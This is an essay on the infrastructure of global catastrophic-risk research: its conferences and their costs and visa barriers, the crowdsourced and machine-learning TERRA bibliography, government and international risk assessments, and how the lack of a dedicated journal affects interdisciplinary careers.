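The Center for the Study of Bioethics, based in Belgrade, has organised two conferences under the title *Existential Threats and Other Disasters*. The first was in Budva in May 2024 and was followed by a special issue of a journal. The second was in Paris in June 2026, with the Hastings Center, Columbia University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong as partners. The Center wrote afterwards that the lectures and panels had "fostered a meaningful dialogue", but it did not report any conclusions. Its meetings approach catastrophe through bioethics, so they suit philosophers of human enhancement better than researchers who model crop failure.

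Leuven now regularly hosts discussion of catastrophic risks from AI. The first conference, listed in PhilEvents' *Large-Scale Risks of AI*, ran for three days in May 2025 at the university's Institute of Philosophy. *Thoughts from the International Conference on Large Scale AI Risk in Leuven* (Kempermann, 2025) reports that most presenters had some background in philosophy, that the audience was much more mixed, and that the best discussions came after talks and over coffee. For the 2026 edition, Rebera (2025), in *The Large-Scale Risks of AI*, asked for work that a broad audience could follow. Referees judged abstracts of up to 400 words without seeing the authors' names. That gives unknown researchers a fairer chance than an invitation list, though 400 words is not much evidence of quality.

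Three more meetings in 2026 add to the European total:

- Researchers gathered in Vienna on 13 November, the day on which the scientist Heinz von Foerster had calculated in 1960 that population growth would become infinite. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that the agenda ran from superintelligent computers to antibiotic resistance.
- ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* met in Reykjavík on 12 and 13 October to discuss catastrophic climate risk with scientists, funders, Indigenous leaders and others.
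- The *Danish AI Safety Conference*, which presents itself as the country's first national meeting on the existential threat from AI, had 60 free places.

AI also has large gatherings, such as The Curve, which brings a few hundred researchers, executives, activists and politicians to Berkeley each year. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes sessions on whether people can keep control of AI. Much of the conference runs under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard without identifying the speaker. This probably makes executives more candid, but it makes the discussion difficult to cite.

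### Sessions inside larger conferences

Researchers can also present work on catastrophic risk at the conferences of established disciplines. The Society for Risk Analysis, which brings together toxicologists, engineers, lawyers and policy analysts, is an obvious host. Its European branch met in Alicante from 26 to 29 May 2026. *What the Latest European Risk Analysis Conference Means for Global Risk* (Boyd, 2026) complained that only "a handful of keynotes and one session" dealt with systemic or global catastrophic risk. Most talks concerned particular banks, regional floods or household security. Boyd made the same criticism of the society's Australasian conference in Christchurch in January 2026.

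Boyd has argued for years that governments neglect catastrophes, and could attend only part of the programme because sessions ran in parallel. Boyd's complaint is still plausible, since a general risk conference accepts talks roughly in proportion to what its members study, and most of them study ordinary risks.

The visit seems to have been worthwhile. A speaker from the European Commission presented a catalogue of 47 risks and what governments are doing to reduce them. Benjamin Trump, the society's president, modelled the trade and political networks of the late Bronze Age. In his model, losing one region did little lasting damage, but losing two at once could cause the whole system to collapse. An EU-funded project on resilience keeps a library of scenarios that includes supervolcanoes, solar storms and asteroid impacts. These people work on global catastrophes but do not necessarily belong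 to the community that meets in Cambridge, so a researcher who attended only dedicated meetings might never come across them.

### What a trip to Cambridge costs

The Cambridge ticket is cheap for an academic conference, but C2D3 told attendees in its notice to expect to cover the full cost of attending. Kenyans need a visa to visit Britain, and the British government raised the fee for the standard one to £127 in April 2025. A researcher from Nairobi would pay £1,147 before meals for the visa, the £120 ticket, a £600 flight and three nights in a room at £100 a night. The flight and room prices are round numbers for illustration. A researcher from São Paulo, who needs only an electronic travel authorisation (£16 from the same month), would pay £1,036 if the flight cost the same.

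The ticket is only about a tenth of either total, so the £60 student discount would hardly help. Money for the flight and room would help more, and CSER offered a limited number of need-based bursaries for tickets, travel or accommodation. The number awarded is not public.

Stanford's 2023 conference was free and included meals, but the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative did not cover travel costs. For the Reykjavík summit, ARC offered travel funding and compensation to Indigenous and young leaders, people from the Global South and others who might struggle to pay.

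The bioethics meetings are much more expensive. PhilEvents' *Existential Threats to Humanity* lists an early fee of €650 for Budva, or €350 for graduate students. Paris fees started at the same level. According to the Center for the Study of Bioethics, regular attendees there paid €1,300 from mid-April and €2,000 at the door, and speakers paid as much as listeners. A graduate student who registered on site would have paid €1,000, around seven times the full Cambridge price.

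### Visas and early deadlines

Fees that rise as a conference approaches are especially hard on people who need a visa. The €650 early rate for Paris ended on 12 November 2025. Travellers can apply for a short-stay visa to France and its neighbours no more than six months before a trip, so the earliest they could apply for this conference was 11 December. Nobody could therefore get a visa for it before the early rate ended, and the organisers gave no refunds to people who cancelled.

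In a notice for an event on another subject, the University of Antwerp advised people from outside the EU to register early because a visa application can take up to three months. A Kenyan philosopher who applied on the first possible day for Paris and waited that long would have had an answer on 11 March, when the fee stood at €1,150. Registering before the answer came would have saved €500 but risked losing €650 if the visa was refused. Colleagues from Berlin or São Paulo did not face this choice, since Germans and Brazilians can make short visits to France without a visa.

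Other organisers have been more accommodating. CSER gave full refunds on registration for its 2024 conference until 26 August, three weeks before the start. Leuven's referees were due to reply by 1 March 2026 for a meeting in late June, which leaves 16 weeks, just enough for a three-month wait. The London School of Economics hosts an event in a neighbouring field this month, PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, on how to decide which of the world's problems matter most. Its organisers planned to answer applicants by 18 November, which left successful applicants six weeks at most.

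Kenyans and Brazilians need a visa to enter the United States. In 2023 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative said that it could not sponsor visas, and suggested that anyone who found visas or travel too difficult attend online. Nobody seems to have counted how many catastrophic-risk researchers have missed a meeting because their visa was refused or decided too late.

### What online access changes

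People who attend online need no flight or visa and avoid most of the cost. In 2022, when the Cambridge conference had no seats left, anyone could still register to watch online. The number of people who did so from Africa, Asia or Latin America is not public, so it is impossible to say how much online access changed the audience.

Time zones still make online attendance harder for some people far from the venue. The 2026 Stanford symposium ran from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Pacific time, which was 7 p.m. to 3 a.m. in Nairobi but afternoon and evening in São Paulo. The 2022 Cambridge conference opened at 9:30 a.m., which was late morning in Nairobi but 5:30 a.m. in São Paulo. Two hybrid meetings a year, one in North America and one in Europe, would serve both cities tolerably well, and the field briefly had roughly that.

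Informal conversations are harder to hold online than talks. In 2023, Stanford gave all participants software for arranging private meetings and joining virtual discussion spaces. But Kempermann's account of Leuven suggests that much of the value lies in coffee-break conversations between people from different disciplines, and strangers rarely start talking by chance on a video platform. Online access is probably better at spreading research than at starting collaborations.

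### Regional organisations

Researchers outside rich countries don't need to depend on invitations to Europe if they have institutions nearby. In Latin America the best known is Riesgos Catastróficos Globales ("Global Catastrophic Risks"), a think tank that Sundaram and Mani describe as an attempt to make the field more diverse. The 2024 Cambridge programme lists it as the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. Mónica Ulloa Ruiz spoke for it on Latin America's role in managing these risks, and Guillem Bas presented a poster on using forecasts to assess risks from AI. In Africa the ILINA Program, which started in Nairobi, supports African researchers working on AI safety and governance.

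Sundaram and Mani could defend their claim that no institution in Asia or Africa "explicitly" focuses on these risks by reading "explicitly" strictly. Their appendix lists Kyoto's graduate school, which has "human survivability" in its name, but the poster one of its members brought to Cambridge in 2024 estimated the radiation dose that solar storms give aircraft passengers, a harm far short of global catastrophe. The appendix also lists the African Centre for Disaster Studies, which covers disasters in general. ILINA concentrates on AI.

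However, Sundaram and Mani also remark that very few institutions anywhere use the terms "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", so a strict reading of that defence would also exclude most of the American and European organisations on their list. A more accurate claim is that Asia and Africa have few such institutions, and that none of them hosts a regular conference for the whole field.

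### A few large meetings or many small ones

Spreading meetings around the world has drawbacks for a field this small. Eighty people at one meeting can form 3,160 pairs, but four regional meetings of twenty allow only 760, all between people from the same region. A climate modeller in London who needs to meet a food storage expert in Nairobi is then less likely to do so. The same eighty people would also have to organise four events instead of one, and the senior researchers whom students hope to meet could not attend them all.

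Gothenburg offers some support for concentration, though the people who praised its community-building had helped to organise it. By contrast, 2026 appears to have few conferences, and they are close together. The Paris conference ended eleven days before the Leuven one began, so anyone coming from another continent for both would have had to stay for the days in between or fly twice.

The number of possible pairs includes only people who attend. If the eighty attendees are nearly all from England and the United States, one large meeting creates many links among people who could have met anyway, but none with people who stayed at home. The meeting could move between continents, as many academic societies' congresses do, but a majority of the field's authors live in Britain and the United States, and most of them would have to fly a long way when it was held elsewhere.

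Paying for more people to come to Cambridge is simpler. Ten full bursaries at the Nairobi price would cost £11,470. If the other seventy people at a meeting of eighty shared that cost, each person's payment would rise from £120 to about £285, roughly half the price of the cheapest regular ticket for Paris.

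## How scattered publication affects finding and combining results

Researchers who cannot travel to a conference rely on what they can find to read. Finding the relevant studies is also the first step in knowledge synthesis, which compares many results and combines them into an overall account. The best evidence of how hard the search is comes from a bibliography that a Cambridge team began building in 2017 with volunteers and a machine-learning program.

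### Reading a journal and guessing the words

If the field had a core journal that printed 40 papers a year, a reviewer looking for everything written on whether societies recover after a collapse could read fifteen years of titles, 600 in all, in a day. The reviewer would pick out the relevant papers, follow their reference lists back to older work, and look up the later papers that cite them. This reading would also show which terms specialists use, so the reviewer could then search databases for those terms to find papers the earlier steps missed.

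Without a core journal, reviewers have to search databases and guess which terms relevant papers use. Two measures of a search's quality are precision, the share of results that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant work that the search returns. Adding alternative search terms usually raises recall and lowers precision. Reviewers can calculate precision by reading the results, but they can only estimate recall because they don't know how many relevant papers the search missed.

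Searches for existential risk research can return unrelated papers. CSER's *All publications*, a list of what the Cambridge search returned, includes a relevant article by Wilson and Boyd on how national risk assessments handle catastrophic and existential risk, but also a paper on making hydrogen from biomass and a 1992 study of frozen human egg cells. The egg-cell study is there because its title begins with "Survival of human", one of the search phrases.

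Even documents about global dangers use "existential risk" inconsistently. Jehn and colleagues found that most studies in their pandemics cluster use the term loosely, to mean something very bad. In the climate cluster, only two documents discuss what an existential risk from climate change would be. One defines it as a threat to the survival and basic needs of anyone from an individual to humanity at large. The other uses temperature, classing warming above 5°C as worse than catastrophic. Combining estimates based on these two definitions would not make sense.

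Relevant work also goes by other names, among them polycrisis, global systemic risk, infinite risk, ultimate harm and derailment risk. Some of it uses no special name, and a search for "existential risk" can miss it. For example, such a search does not find the work of University of Helsinki researchers on food shocks large enough to count as global catastrophes, and their papers do not connect to the field's literature. It also misses the *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which discusses human extinction as a reason for giving future costs less weight than present ones.

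Jehn and colleagues recommend coining more specialised terms, such as "global catastrophic food failure", which means a worldwide food shortfall of at least 5% lasting for years. A precise term helps the people who adopt it find one another, but it can also split a literature when others keep using older terms. Food security researchers now write about an "abrupt sunlight reduction scenario", which covers both volcanic eruptions and nuclear winter. Climate scientists began studying nuclear winter decades earlier and have little reason to change their vocabulary, so a reviewer now has to search for both phrases.

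### TERRA, the living bibliography

The Cambridge project is the Existential Risk Research Assessment, or TERRA. *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning*, by Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2024), describes the project and first appeared in *Futures* in 2020. The team started with the search terms used for an earlier bibliography, which covered work up to 2013, and ran them through Scopus. Whenever the search missed a paper that was in both the older bibliography and Scopus, they looked for a phrase that would catch it. The final list had 29 phrases for searching titles, abstracts and keywords, including "doom" and "human survival".

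Anyone could volunteer to sort the results. The team recruited through social media, CSER's website and a workshop at the 2018 Cambridge conference, and offered co-authorship to anyone who assessed at least 500 papers. Volunteers saw titles and abstracts in random order and marked each paper as relevant or irrelevant. To count as relevant, a paper had to deal explicitly with the possibility, probability, impact or management of a global catastrophe, which the team defined as one that kills about 10 million people or more. An estimate of the chance that an asteroid kills everyone would qualify, but a study of the rocks left by an ancient impact would not.

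By 31 August 2018, 51 volunteers had assessed 10,001 of the 12,635 papers in the database, and at least one volunteer had marked 2,313 of them as relevant. The volunteers often disagreed. At least two had assessed 5,961 of the papers, but at least two had marked only 628 of these as relevant.

Shackelford and colleagues measured agreement on each paper as the share of assessors who gave the more common answer. The lowest possible score is 50%, which is what a paper gets when two assessors disagree. The 1,722 papers that at least one assessor considered relevant averaged 56%. The average for all 5,961 papers was 87%, but only because everyone agreed that the other 4,239 were irrelevant.

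Agreement among the volunteers was highest for biotechnology, at 74%, and above average for AI, climate change, natural pandemics and cosmic dangers such as asteroids, but no better than average for ecosystem failure and for war or terrorism. Shackelford and colleagues warned against neglecting subjects that seem less typical of the field. The volunteers were self-selected, so their views may not match those of researchers in general. Even so, the editors of a dedicated journal would have to decide whether each paper on war or biodiversity belonged in the field.

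The team then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on four fifths of the sorted abstracts and kept the rest for testing. The network took the first 200 words of each abstract, represented every word as a list of numbers reflecting its relationship to the others, and calculated the probability that the paper was relevant. The team produced three versions by setting the cut-off at different probabilities. The table shows the results for the 2,758 papers that no volunteer had yet assessed.

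| Version | Recall | Precision | Papers left to read | Expected relevant papers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 |

The last column is an estimate because recall and precision were measured on the test papers. With the high-recall version, a reader can skip 1,500 abstracts, a little over half of the total, and misses about one relevant paper in 25. With the low-recall version, a reader has only 243 abstracts to read but misses half the relevant papers. CSER's *Machine Learning* reports almost identical figures for another round of training.

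Shackelford and colleagues concluded that the network worked well for recommending papers and quick reviews, where speed matters more than completeness. Its predictions went out in a monthly email, and a paper entered the bibliography only after a person had assessed it. The twelve updates that CSER published for 2020 contain 73 papers, about six a month, which one researcher could easily keep up with.

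It is unclear whether CSER still maintains TERRA in 2026. The editors of the 2024 reprint wrote that it was still maintained, and CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)* still describes monthly additions. But the last selection in CSER's *TERRA updates 2019-2021* is from January 2021, and the latest clear sign of new material is a 2024 article on preventing nuclear war.

According to TERRA's own guide, CSER's *Key concepts*, volunteers were sometimes too permissive because they did not want to exclude anything that someone might find relevant. CSER has since clarified the criteria and removed some of the irrelevant papers by hand. TERRA also misses many books and all forum posts because it depends on Scopus, which mostly covers journal articles. Its most useful product may be the 10,001 human judgements, which show how unclear the field's boundaries are.

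### Subjects that a phrase search leaves out

Jehn and colleagues searched a different catalogue with only two phrases and found no cluster on nuclear war, very little on ecosystem collapse or asteroids, and nothing on conflict between great powers as a global catastrophic risk. The gap on nuclear war is the most surprising because policymakers have long cared about the subject. Jehn and colleagues cite Boyd and Wilson, who counted mentions of hazards to human existence in the United Nations' digital library and found that 69% concerned nuclear war.

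One explanation for the gaps on nuclear war and ecosystem collapse is that older research communities already studied these topics and had no need for the field's terms. The gap on asteroids may instead exist because a large impact is unlikely any time soon and would have effects similar to those of a huge eruption or a nuclear winter.

The first explanation is plausible but incomplete. Climate research is also old and has its own journals, yet climate change is the second-largest subject in the dataset. Perhaps some climate researchers found the field's terms useful and nuclear specialists did not, or catastrophic-risk researchers chose to write more about the climate.

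A subject can be missing from a review because its studies are hard to find or because few have been done. Jehn and colleagues name studies of nuclear winter that simulate the climate after a nuclear war and use the results to estimate the loss of food. A reviewer who knows where to look can find these. On ecosystem collapse, ecologists have published a great deal about the loss of species and habitats, but few researchers seem to have asked how it could lead to a global catastrophe, and better searching would not fill that gap.

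A new journal would help somewhat with both problems. It could commission a review that gathered the main references on nuclear winter, and it could call for papers on ecosystem collapse, but it could not easily draw climate modellers' best work away from established journals. If it published 40 of the roughly 150 documents the field produces each year, reviewers would find those 40 quickly but would still need to search for the other 110, as well as for work that uses different terms.

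Jehn and colleagues write that the field may be too small for its own journal, or may do better to publish in other fields' journals and build connections there. They also suggest a curated collection of preprints, which would gather papers while letting researchers keep publishing in their usual journals. A shared keyword would take even less effort. If researchers in any discipline added "global catastrophic risk" to the keywords of relevant papers, one search would find those papers, but specialists who don't identify with the field would have to be persuaded to do it.

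### Assessments made without a journal

The organisers of an assessment report choose which dangers to cover and ask specialists to summarise what is known about each, rather than collecting publications that use a certain phrase. This is why such reports can cover nuclear war and asteroids well even when the field's own literature does not.

The most systematic example resulted from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the US Congress passed in 2022. The act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The research organisation RAND carried it out. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each, it describes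 the worst consequences, the likelihood where it could be estimated, the quality of the evidence and ways to reduce the risk.

Reporting risks in a common format makes some comparisons possible. Willis and colleagues put the annual probability of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000, or about 1 in 500 over the 30 years the Act covers. They expect an asteroid large enough for global devastation about once every 10 million years, or a chance of about 3 in a million over the same period. By these estimates, a supereruption is several hundred times more likely, though its global effects are less certain.

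Other comparisons fail because the estimates barely limit how high or low the risk could be. Published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling on AI risk. More journals might have produced more studies, but better publishing would not necessarily narrow the range of nuclear estimates, because nuclear risk depends on human decisions and can change quickly.

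RAND had the report peer-reviewed, with comments from the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff among others. But only one of its 19 authors worked on the chapter on asteroids and comets. A reader who disagrees with that chapter can write to RAND or publish a reply elsewhere, whereas a journal would normally have a place to publish such an exchange.

The *Global Catastrophic Risks* reports come closest to a regular publication. Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth's Stability, New Report Warns* (2025) lists seven earlier editions since 2016 and notes that the Global Challenges Foundation now publishes the report every two years. The 2026 edition covers the main subjects missing from Jehn and colleagues' dataset. But it has no chapter on supervolcanoes and covers AI only in military decision-making, so anyone who wants the full range of risks also needs RAND's report.

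The United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council commissioned a review by Sundaram and Mani as background for a shorter briefing note, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*. Sundaram and Mani also helped write the note. However, the review is dated May 2025, so an official who wanted to check the note against it in 2023 may not have been able to. Publishing both in a journal would at least have given them a clear order and a shared record.

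The International AI Safety Report is the field's largest assessment of any single risk. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. The first edition's reference list marks work from AI companies with an asterisk, which lets the report use research from outside ordinary journals while showing where it came from. The report covers only general-purpose AI, so it does not compare AI with other catastrophes.

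These reports are easy to overlook. The World Academy of Art and Science keeps a directory of risk reports with short summaries, but it also lists an Ipsos opinion survey and a dashboard of political risks for investors. The reports are also hard to combine when their definitions differ. For example, an estimate for a threshold of 10 million deaths cannot be used in place of one for a tenth of humanity.

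### The climate panel as a model

Jehn and colleagues suggest that the field could learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose regular assessments have given climate science influence over policy and a shared account of its findings. The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments nominate authors, who draft the assessments and revise them after comments from outside experts and governments. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Authors may cite reports not published in journals but have to check their quality.

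Climate assessment works partly because climate science already had strong journals. Assessment authors can usually assume that specialist referees have examined a study, so they can focus on weighing it against others. People who assess AI risk using forum posts have to check the posts' claims themselves as well as weigh them against other work. RAND's assessment could draw on mature literatures on asteroids and volcanoes, but there was no comparable literature on AI.

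The IPCC's 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors and cited more than 14,000 references, about thirteen times the 1,105 documents that Jehn and colleagues kept in their map of catastrophic-risk research. A much smaller team, the size of RAND's, could read all 1,105 documents, with fewer than 60 per person. Covering the relevant work in climate science, epidemiology and nuclear policy would be harder because there is far more of it.

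Government approval gives the IPCC its political weight, but it would be slow to arrange for a similar assessment of catastrophic risks. For example, nuclear-armed states would have to agree on sentences about nuclear war. An assessment by researchers alone could start sooner and be worded more plainly, but governments could ignore it more easily.

### What AI-based search changes

Language models have made screening far cheaper. At 200 words each, abstracts for all 12,635 papers in the 2018 TERRA database would total about 2.5 million words, or over 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). A model could read them all for less than $20 at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, while a person spending one minute on each abstract would need about 210 hours.

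Accuracy has improved as well. In June 2025 Christian Cao and colleagues reported that otto-SR, a system that uses language models to screen studies and extract data for medical reviews, found 96.7% of the relevant studies in their tests. Two human reviewers following the usual procedure found 81.7%, and were only slightly better than otto-SR at rejecting irrelevant studies. The team also used the system to redo and update twelve reviews from Cochrane, the main organisation for systematic reviews in medicine. This took two days, and they estimated that it would ordinarily take about twelve years of work.

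CSER's guide to TERRA says that language models may improve both precision and recall, but that it "may be too soon" to adopt them. That caution now seems excessive for screening, though screening is easier in medicine. A medical reviewer can specify the drug, the patients and the type of trial, and two competent people will mostly agree on whether a study qualifies. TERRA's volunteers could not agree as consistently on which papers qualified.

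Models can also help find relevant work that uses different terms, a problem that lists of search phrases never solved. A model can identify a paper on soot and harvests as relevant to human survival even if the paper never mentions existential risk. A search tool that covers the open web can also find forum posts that scholarly databases omit. A graduate student with a good search tool therefore depends less on knowing which journals the field uses, which weakens the case for a journal as a place to find papers.

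AI search tools still can't read a paywalled paper unless someone has paid for access. They also return forum posts and refereed articles side by side, leaving the user to decide how much to trust each. Reviewers may struggle to repeat a search if the model or its index has since changed, whereas anyone can rerun a search using TERRA's 29 phrases.

Keeping a synthesis current also takes work beyond finding papers. An online review of research on societal collapse revises its posts as new studies appear, and *April 2026 Updates* (2026) describes an "ever larger backlog" of posts that need revision. Readers like the updates at least as much as the other posts, but updating leaves less time to cover new topics. A journal could give people a reason to do this work by publishing revised reviews as articles, though it would not remove the work.

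CSER could test the new models with little effort on its 10,001 sorted abstracts. The fairest test would use only the papers that several volunteers judged the same way, because on the rest, a model that disagreed with one volunteer would often agree with another.

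## Careers in a field without its own journal

Better search tools make a paper's journal less important to readers, but it still matters to authors because university hiring committees treat a journal's name as a sign of quality. Researchers in a field without its own journal usually publish in other disciplines' journals.

### How a paper turns into a job

A hiring committee with 200 applications cannot read everyone's work, so it looks for quick signs of quality. Business schools have formal journal grades. The British Association of Business Schools publishes them, from 1 to 4*, in a guide meant to inform "appointment, promotion and reward committees", among others. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues, 2011) cites evidence that the grades of a department's journals were by far the strongest predictor of its result in Britain's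 2008 national research assessment, although the assessors did not formally use them. Philosophers and climate scientists may have no official list, but they have a fair idea of which journals their colleagues respect.

To get into a respected journal, a paper on existential risk has to satisfy referees from an established discipline, such as philosophy or climate science, who ask what it adds to their field. Participants in *Not real or too soft?* (2025), a study of interdisciplinary software engineering, said that editors and referees often considered their work out of scope and that some referees lacked the expertise to judge it. The participants advised others to write narrowly about the journal's field and to choose a lead author from it. A few suggested, more cynically, becoming well established before trying anything interdisciplinary.

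Tailoring a paper to a journal in an established discipline is sensible advice for getting published, but it tends to remove whatever made the work catastrophic-risk research. For example, a paper on whether nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic is more likely to end civilisation would have to drop the comparison and cover a narrower topic, such as the climate effects of soot.

Researchers who publish forum posts and reports avoid referees but earn little formal credit. Jehn and colleagues call forum work "essentially lost" to people outside the communities that read it. A committee that looks up a candidate in a citation database will not see a widely discussed series of posts, so two years spent writing it may look like two years without work.

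Suppose two philosophers apply for the same job with six papers each. One has published all six in philosophy journals, while the other has published one in a philosophy journal and five in *Futures*, *Risk Analysis*, *Health Security*, *AI & Society* and a climate journal. The second candidate may know far more about global catastrophe, but the department wants someone to teach and publish philosophy, and its members recognise only one of the second candidate's journals. To stay in a university, that candidate has to write mainly for philosophers. The alternative is to work at a think tank, a charity or an AI company, where managers can judge the work directly.

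Seth Baum has published in journals across several disciplines and founded the independent institute where Baum works. This fits the pattern, but one career is not enough to show that the spread of journals was the reason for this career path.

Each step is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested any of them on catastrophic-risk researchers, either by surveying them or by following their careers. The studies with good numbers cover interdisciplinary researchers in general, and none compares a field before and after it gained a journal.

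### What it costs to work between disciplines

The clearest evidence of a penalty for interdisciplinary work comes from grant applications. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals, funded or not, that the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme received over five years. Applicants choose from 1,238 research codes and give each chosen code a percentage. Bromham and colleagues arranged the codes in a tree, as biologists do with species, and adapted a measure of biodiversity to score each proposal's interdisciplinarity from 0 to 1. A project combining biology and art scores higher than one combining biochemistry and genetics, and an even split between fields scores higher than a lopsided one.

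On the fitted curve, a proposal that scores 0 has about a 20.5% chance of funding and one that scores 1 has about 14.7%, a relative drop of more than a quarter. The pattern remained after adjusting for the year, main research field, number of investigators and type of university.

Bromham and colleagues suggest that panels may be unable to judge every part of an interdisciplinary proposal, but also that such proposals may be less focused and differ in average quality. The reviewers were therefore not necessarily unfair, and better-matched reviewers would help only if the proposals are as good as the rest.

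A similar pattern appears in hiring. Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, studied 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and then got tenure-track posts, the American route to a permanent job, at 355 universities. They scored each person's doctoral research with the Rao-Stirling index:

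Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of the work that belong to disciplines i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between those disciplines, and the sum runs over every ordered pair. A thesis that draws equally on climate science and agriculture, with a distance of 0.8 between them, scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, because the sum includes the pair in both orders. Adding ethics as an equal third part, also at a distance of 0.8 from each of the other two, raises the score to 0.53.

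Outside mathematics and computing, each 0.1 increase was associated with 10.5% to 13.1% lower odds of a post at a university in the top 5%. A candidate who otherwise had a 10% chance would have about a 9% chance.

The penalty for interdisciplinary training fell mainly on people who took a job in the field of their doctorate. It made little difference for those who moved to another field, and top universities hired proportionally more movers than other universities did. Departments seem to accept outsiders with a clear specialism more readily than insiders whose specialism is hard to place. If so, an atmospheric scientist who wants to work on catastrophe might do better in a policy school than in an atmospheric science department. The exception for computing also matters, because AI is the largest subject in catastrophic risk research.

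Everyone in this sample got a tenure-track job, so the figures cannot show how many people tried and failed, including any catastrophic-risk researchers who gave up on universities.

Journal rankings can add a further penalty. Rafols and colleagues compared three British centres for innovation studies, the study of how new technologies arise and spread, with three leading business schools. They graded each paper from 2006 to 2010 by its journal's rating in the business schools' guide, counting 4* as 5, then looked at how often other researchers cited the papers.

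| Unit | Type | Mean journal grade | Papers in graded journals | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | Innovation studies | 2.82 | 43% | 2.69 |
| Sussex | Innovation studies | 2.65 | 51% | 5.11 |
| Manchester | Innovation studies | 2.54 | 74% | 3.50 |
| Imperial College | Business school | 3.36 | 69% | 5.30 |
| Warwick | Business school | 3.01 | 79% | 2.91 |
| London Business School | Business school | 3.92 | 93% | 5.04 |

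Papers from Sussex and London Business School had almost the same number of citations on average, but the London papers appeared in journals ranked more than a full grade higher. The 21 journals in the top grade were mostly in management, business and finance, while the 166 in grade 2 covered a range of social sciences and some engineering. A Sussex researcher who wrote for energy specialists had little chance of a top grade, however good the paper.

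The citation figures are too imprecise to rank the six units. Adjusting for how often each field cites also moves London ahead of Sussex and widens Imperial's lead, though Rafols and colleagues argue that this adjustment is unfair to papers that cross fields. So the evidence that the guide is biased is stronger than the evidence that the innovation centres were just as good.

The comparison suggests that a dedicated journal may not solve the problem. Innovation studies already had a central journal, *Research Policy*, which published this study, but the field's researchers still scored badly on the list that business-school academics drew up.

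Crossing disciplines has benefits too. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, examined almost 900 scientists at American research centres and their 32,000 articles. A scientist at the 80th percentile for interdisciplinarity published 24 articles, compared with 26 for one at the 20th percentile, but collected 297 citations, compared with 253. A committee would therefore see a 17% gain if it counted citations but a small loss if it counted papers. The more interdisciplinary scientists also had more papers that were cited a lot and more that were cited little, which is a greater risk for someone on a two-year contract than for a professor.

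Leahey and colleagues then tested whether unsympathetic referees explained the lower output, in which case interdisciplinary papers should spend longer in review or go unpublished. At two journals, they found no link between a paper's interdisciplinarity and its time in review, but all 711 articles in that check had been published, so it could not detect rejections. They also looked at working papers that the scientists in their study had posted online. Those that journals later published were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than those that remained unpublished.

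Leahey's (2017) summary of the final version, *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, attributes most of the productivity penalty to the early stages, when people plan and carry out the research and struggle to understand one another. Scientists who kept working with the same partners lost less output. Those who wrote separate papers for separate disciplines published more than others, while the penalty fell on those who mixed distant disciplines in a single paper. The penalty almost disappeared in fields where such mixing is normal.

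These results suggest that stable teams would raise output in catastrophic-risk research more than a new journal would. They also suggest that writing each paper for a single host discipline is a good career strategy, even if nobody then writes the paper that combines the parts.

More recent work on peer review suggests that papers on interdisciplinary topics have the most trouble. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, separate a paper's topic from the knowledge it draws on. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study*, a University of Michigan summary, that interdisciplinary knowledge was associated with success in publication but interdisciplinary topics were not. A paper about harvests that borrows methods from climate science would presumably do well. A general journal of catastrophic risk would be most useful for papers whose topics are interdisciplinary,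 such as one comparing every way in which humanity might die out.

### Posts and training

Institutes can employ researchers whose work does not fit a university department. Of the two university centres that drove the field's early growth, only CSER is still open, and most of the other organisations in Sundaram and Mani's history of the field are outside universities. Whether journal articles matter to a researcher's career therefore often depends on the employer.

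Sundaram and Mani are senior research associates at CSER. In Britain, such research posts usually depend on grants and end when the grant runs out. Lecturers' salaries, by contrast, come largely from teaching, and departments hire lecturers for the subjects they need taught, such as ethics or climatology.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. This is only the institute's account, but if it is accurate, the main problem was the institute's standing with its host department rather than a lack of donors. The institute closed even though its founder, Nick Bostrom, had written some of the field's most cited work.

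Cambridge offers a master's degree in the field, and several organisations run fellowships that give students or recent graduates a few weeks or months of supervised research. Fees from a degree also give the people who teach it income that does not depend on a donor's priorities.

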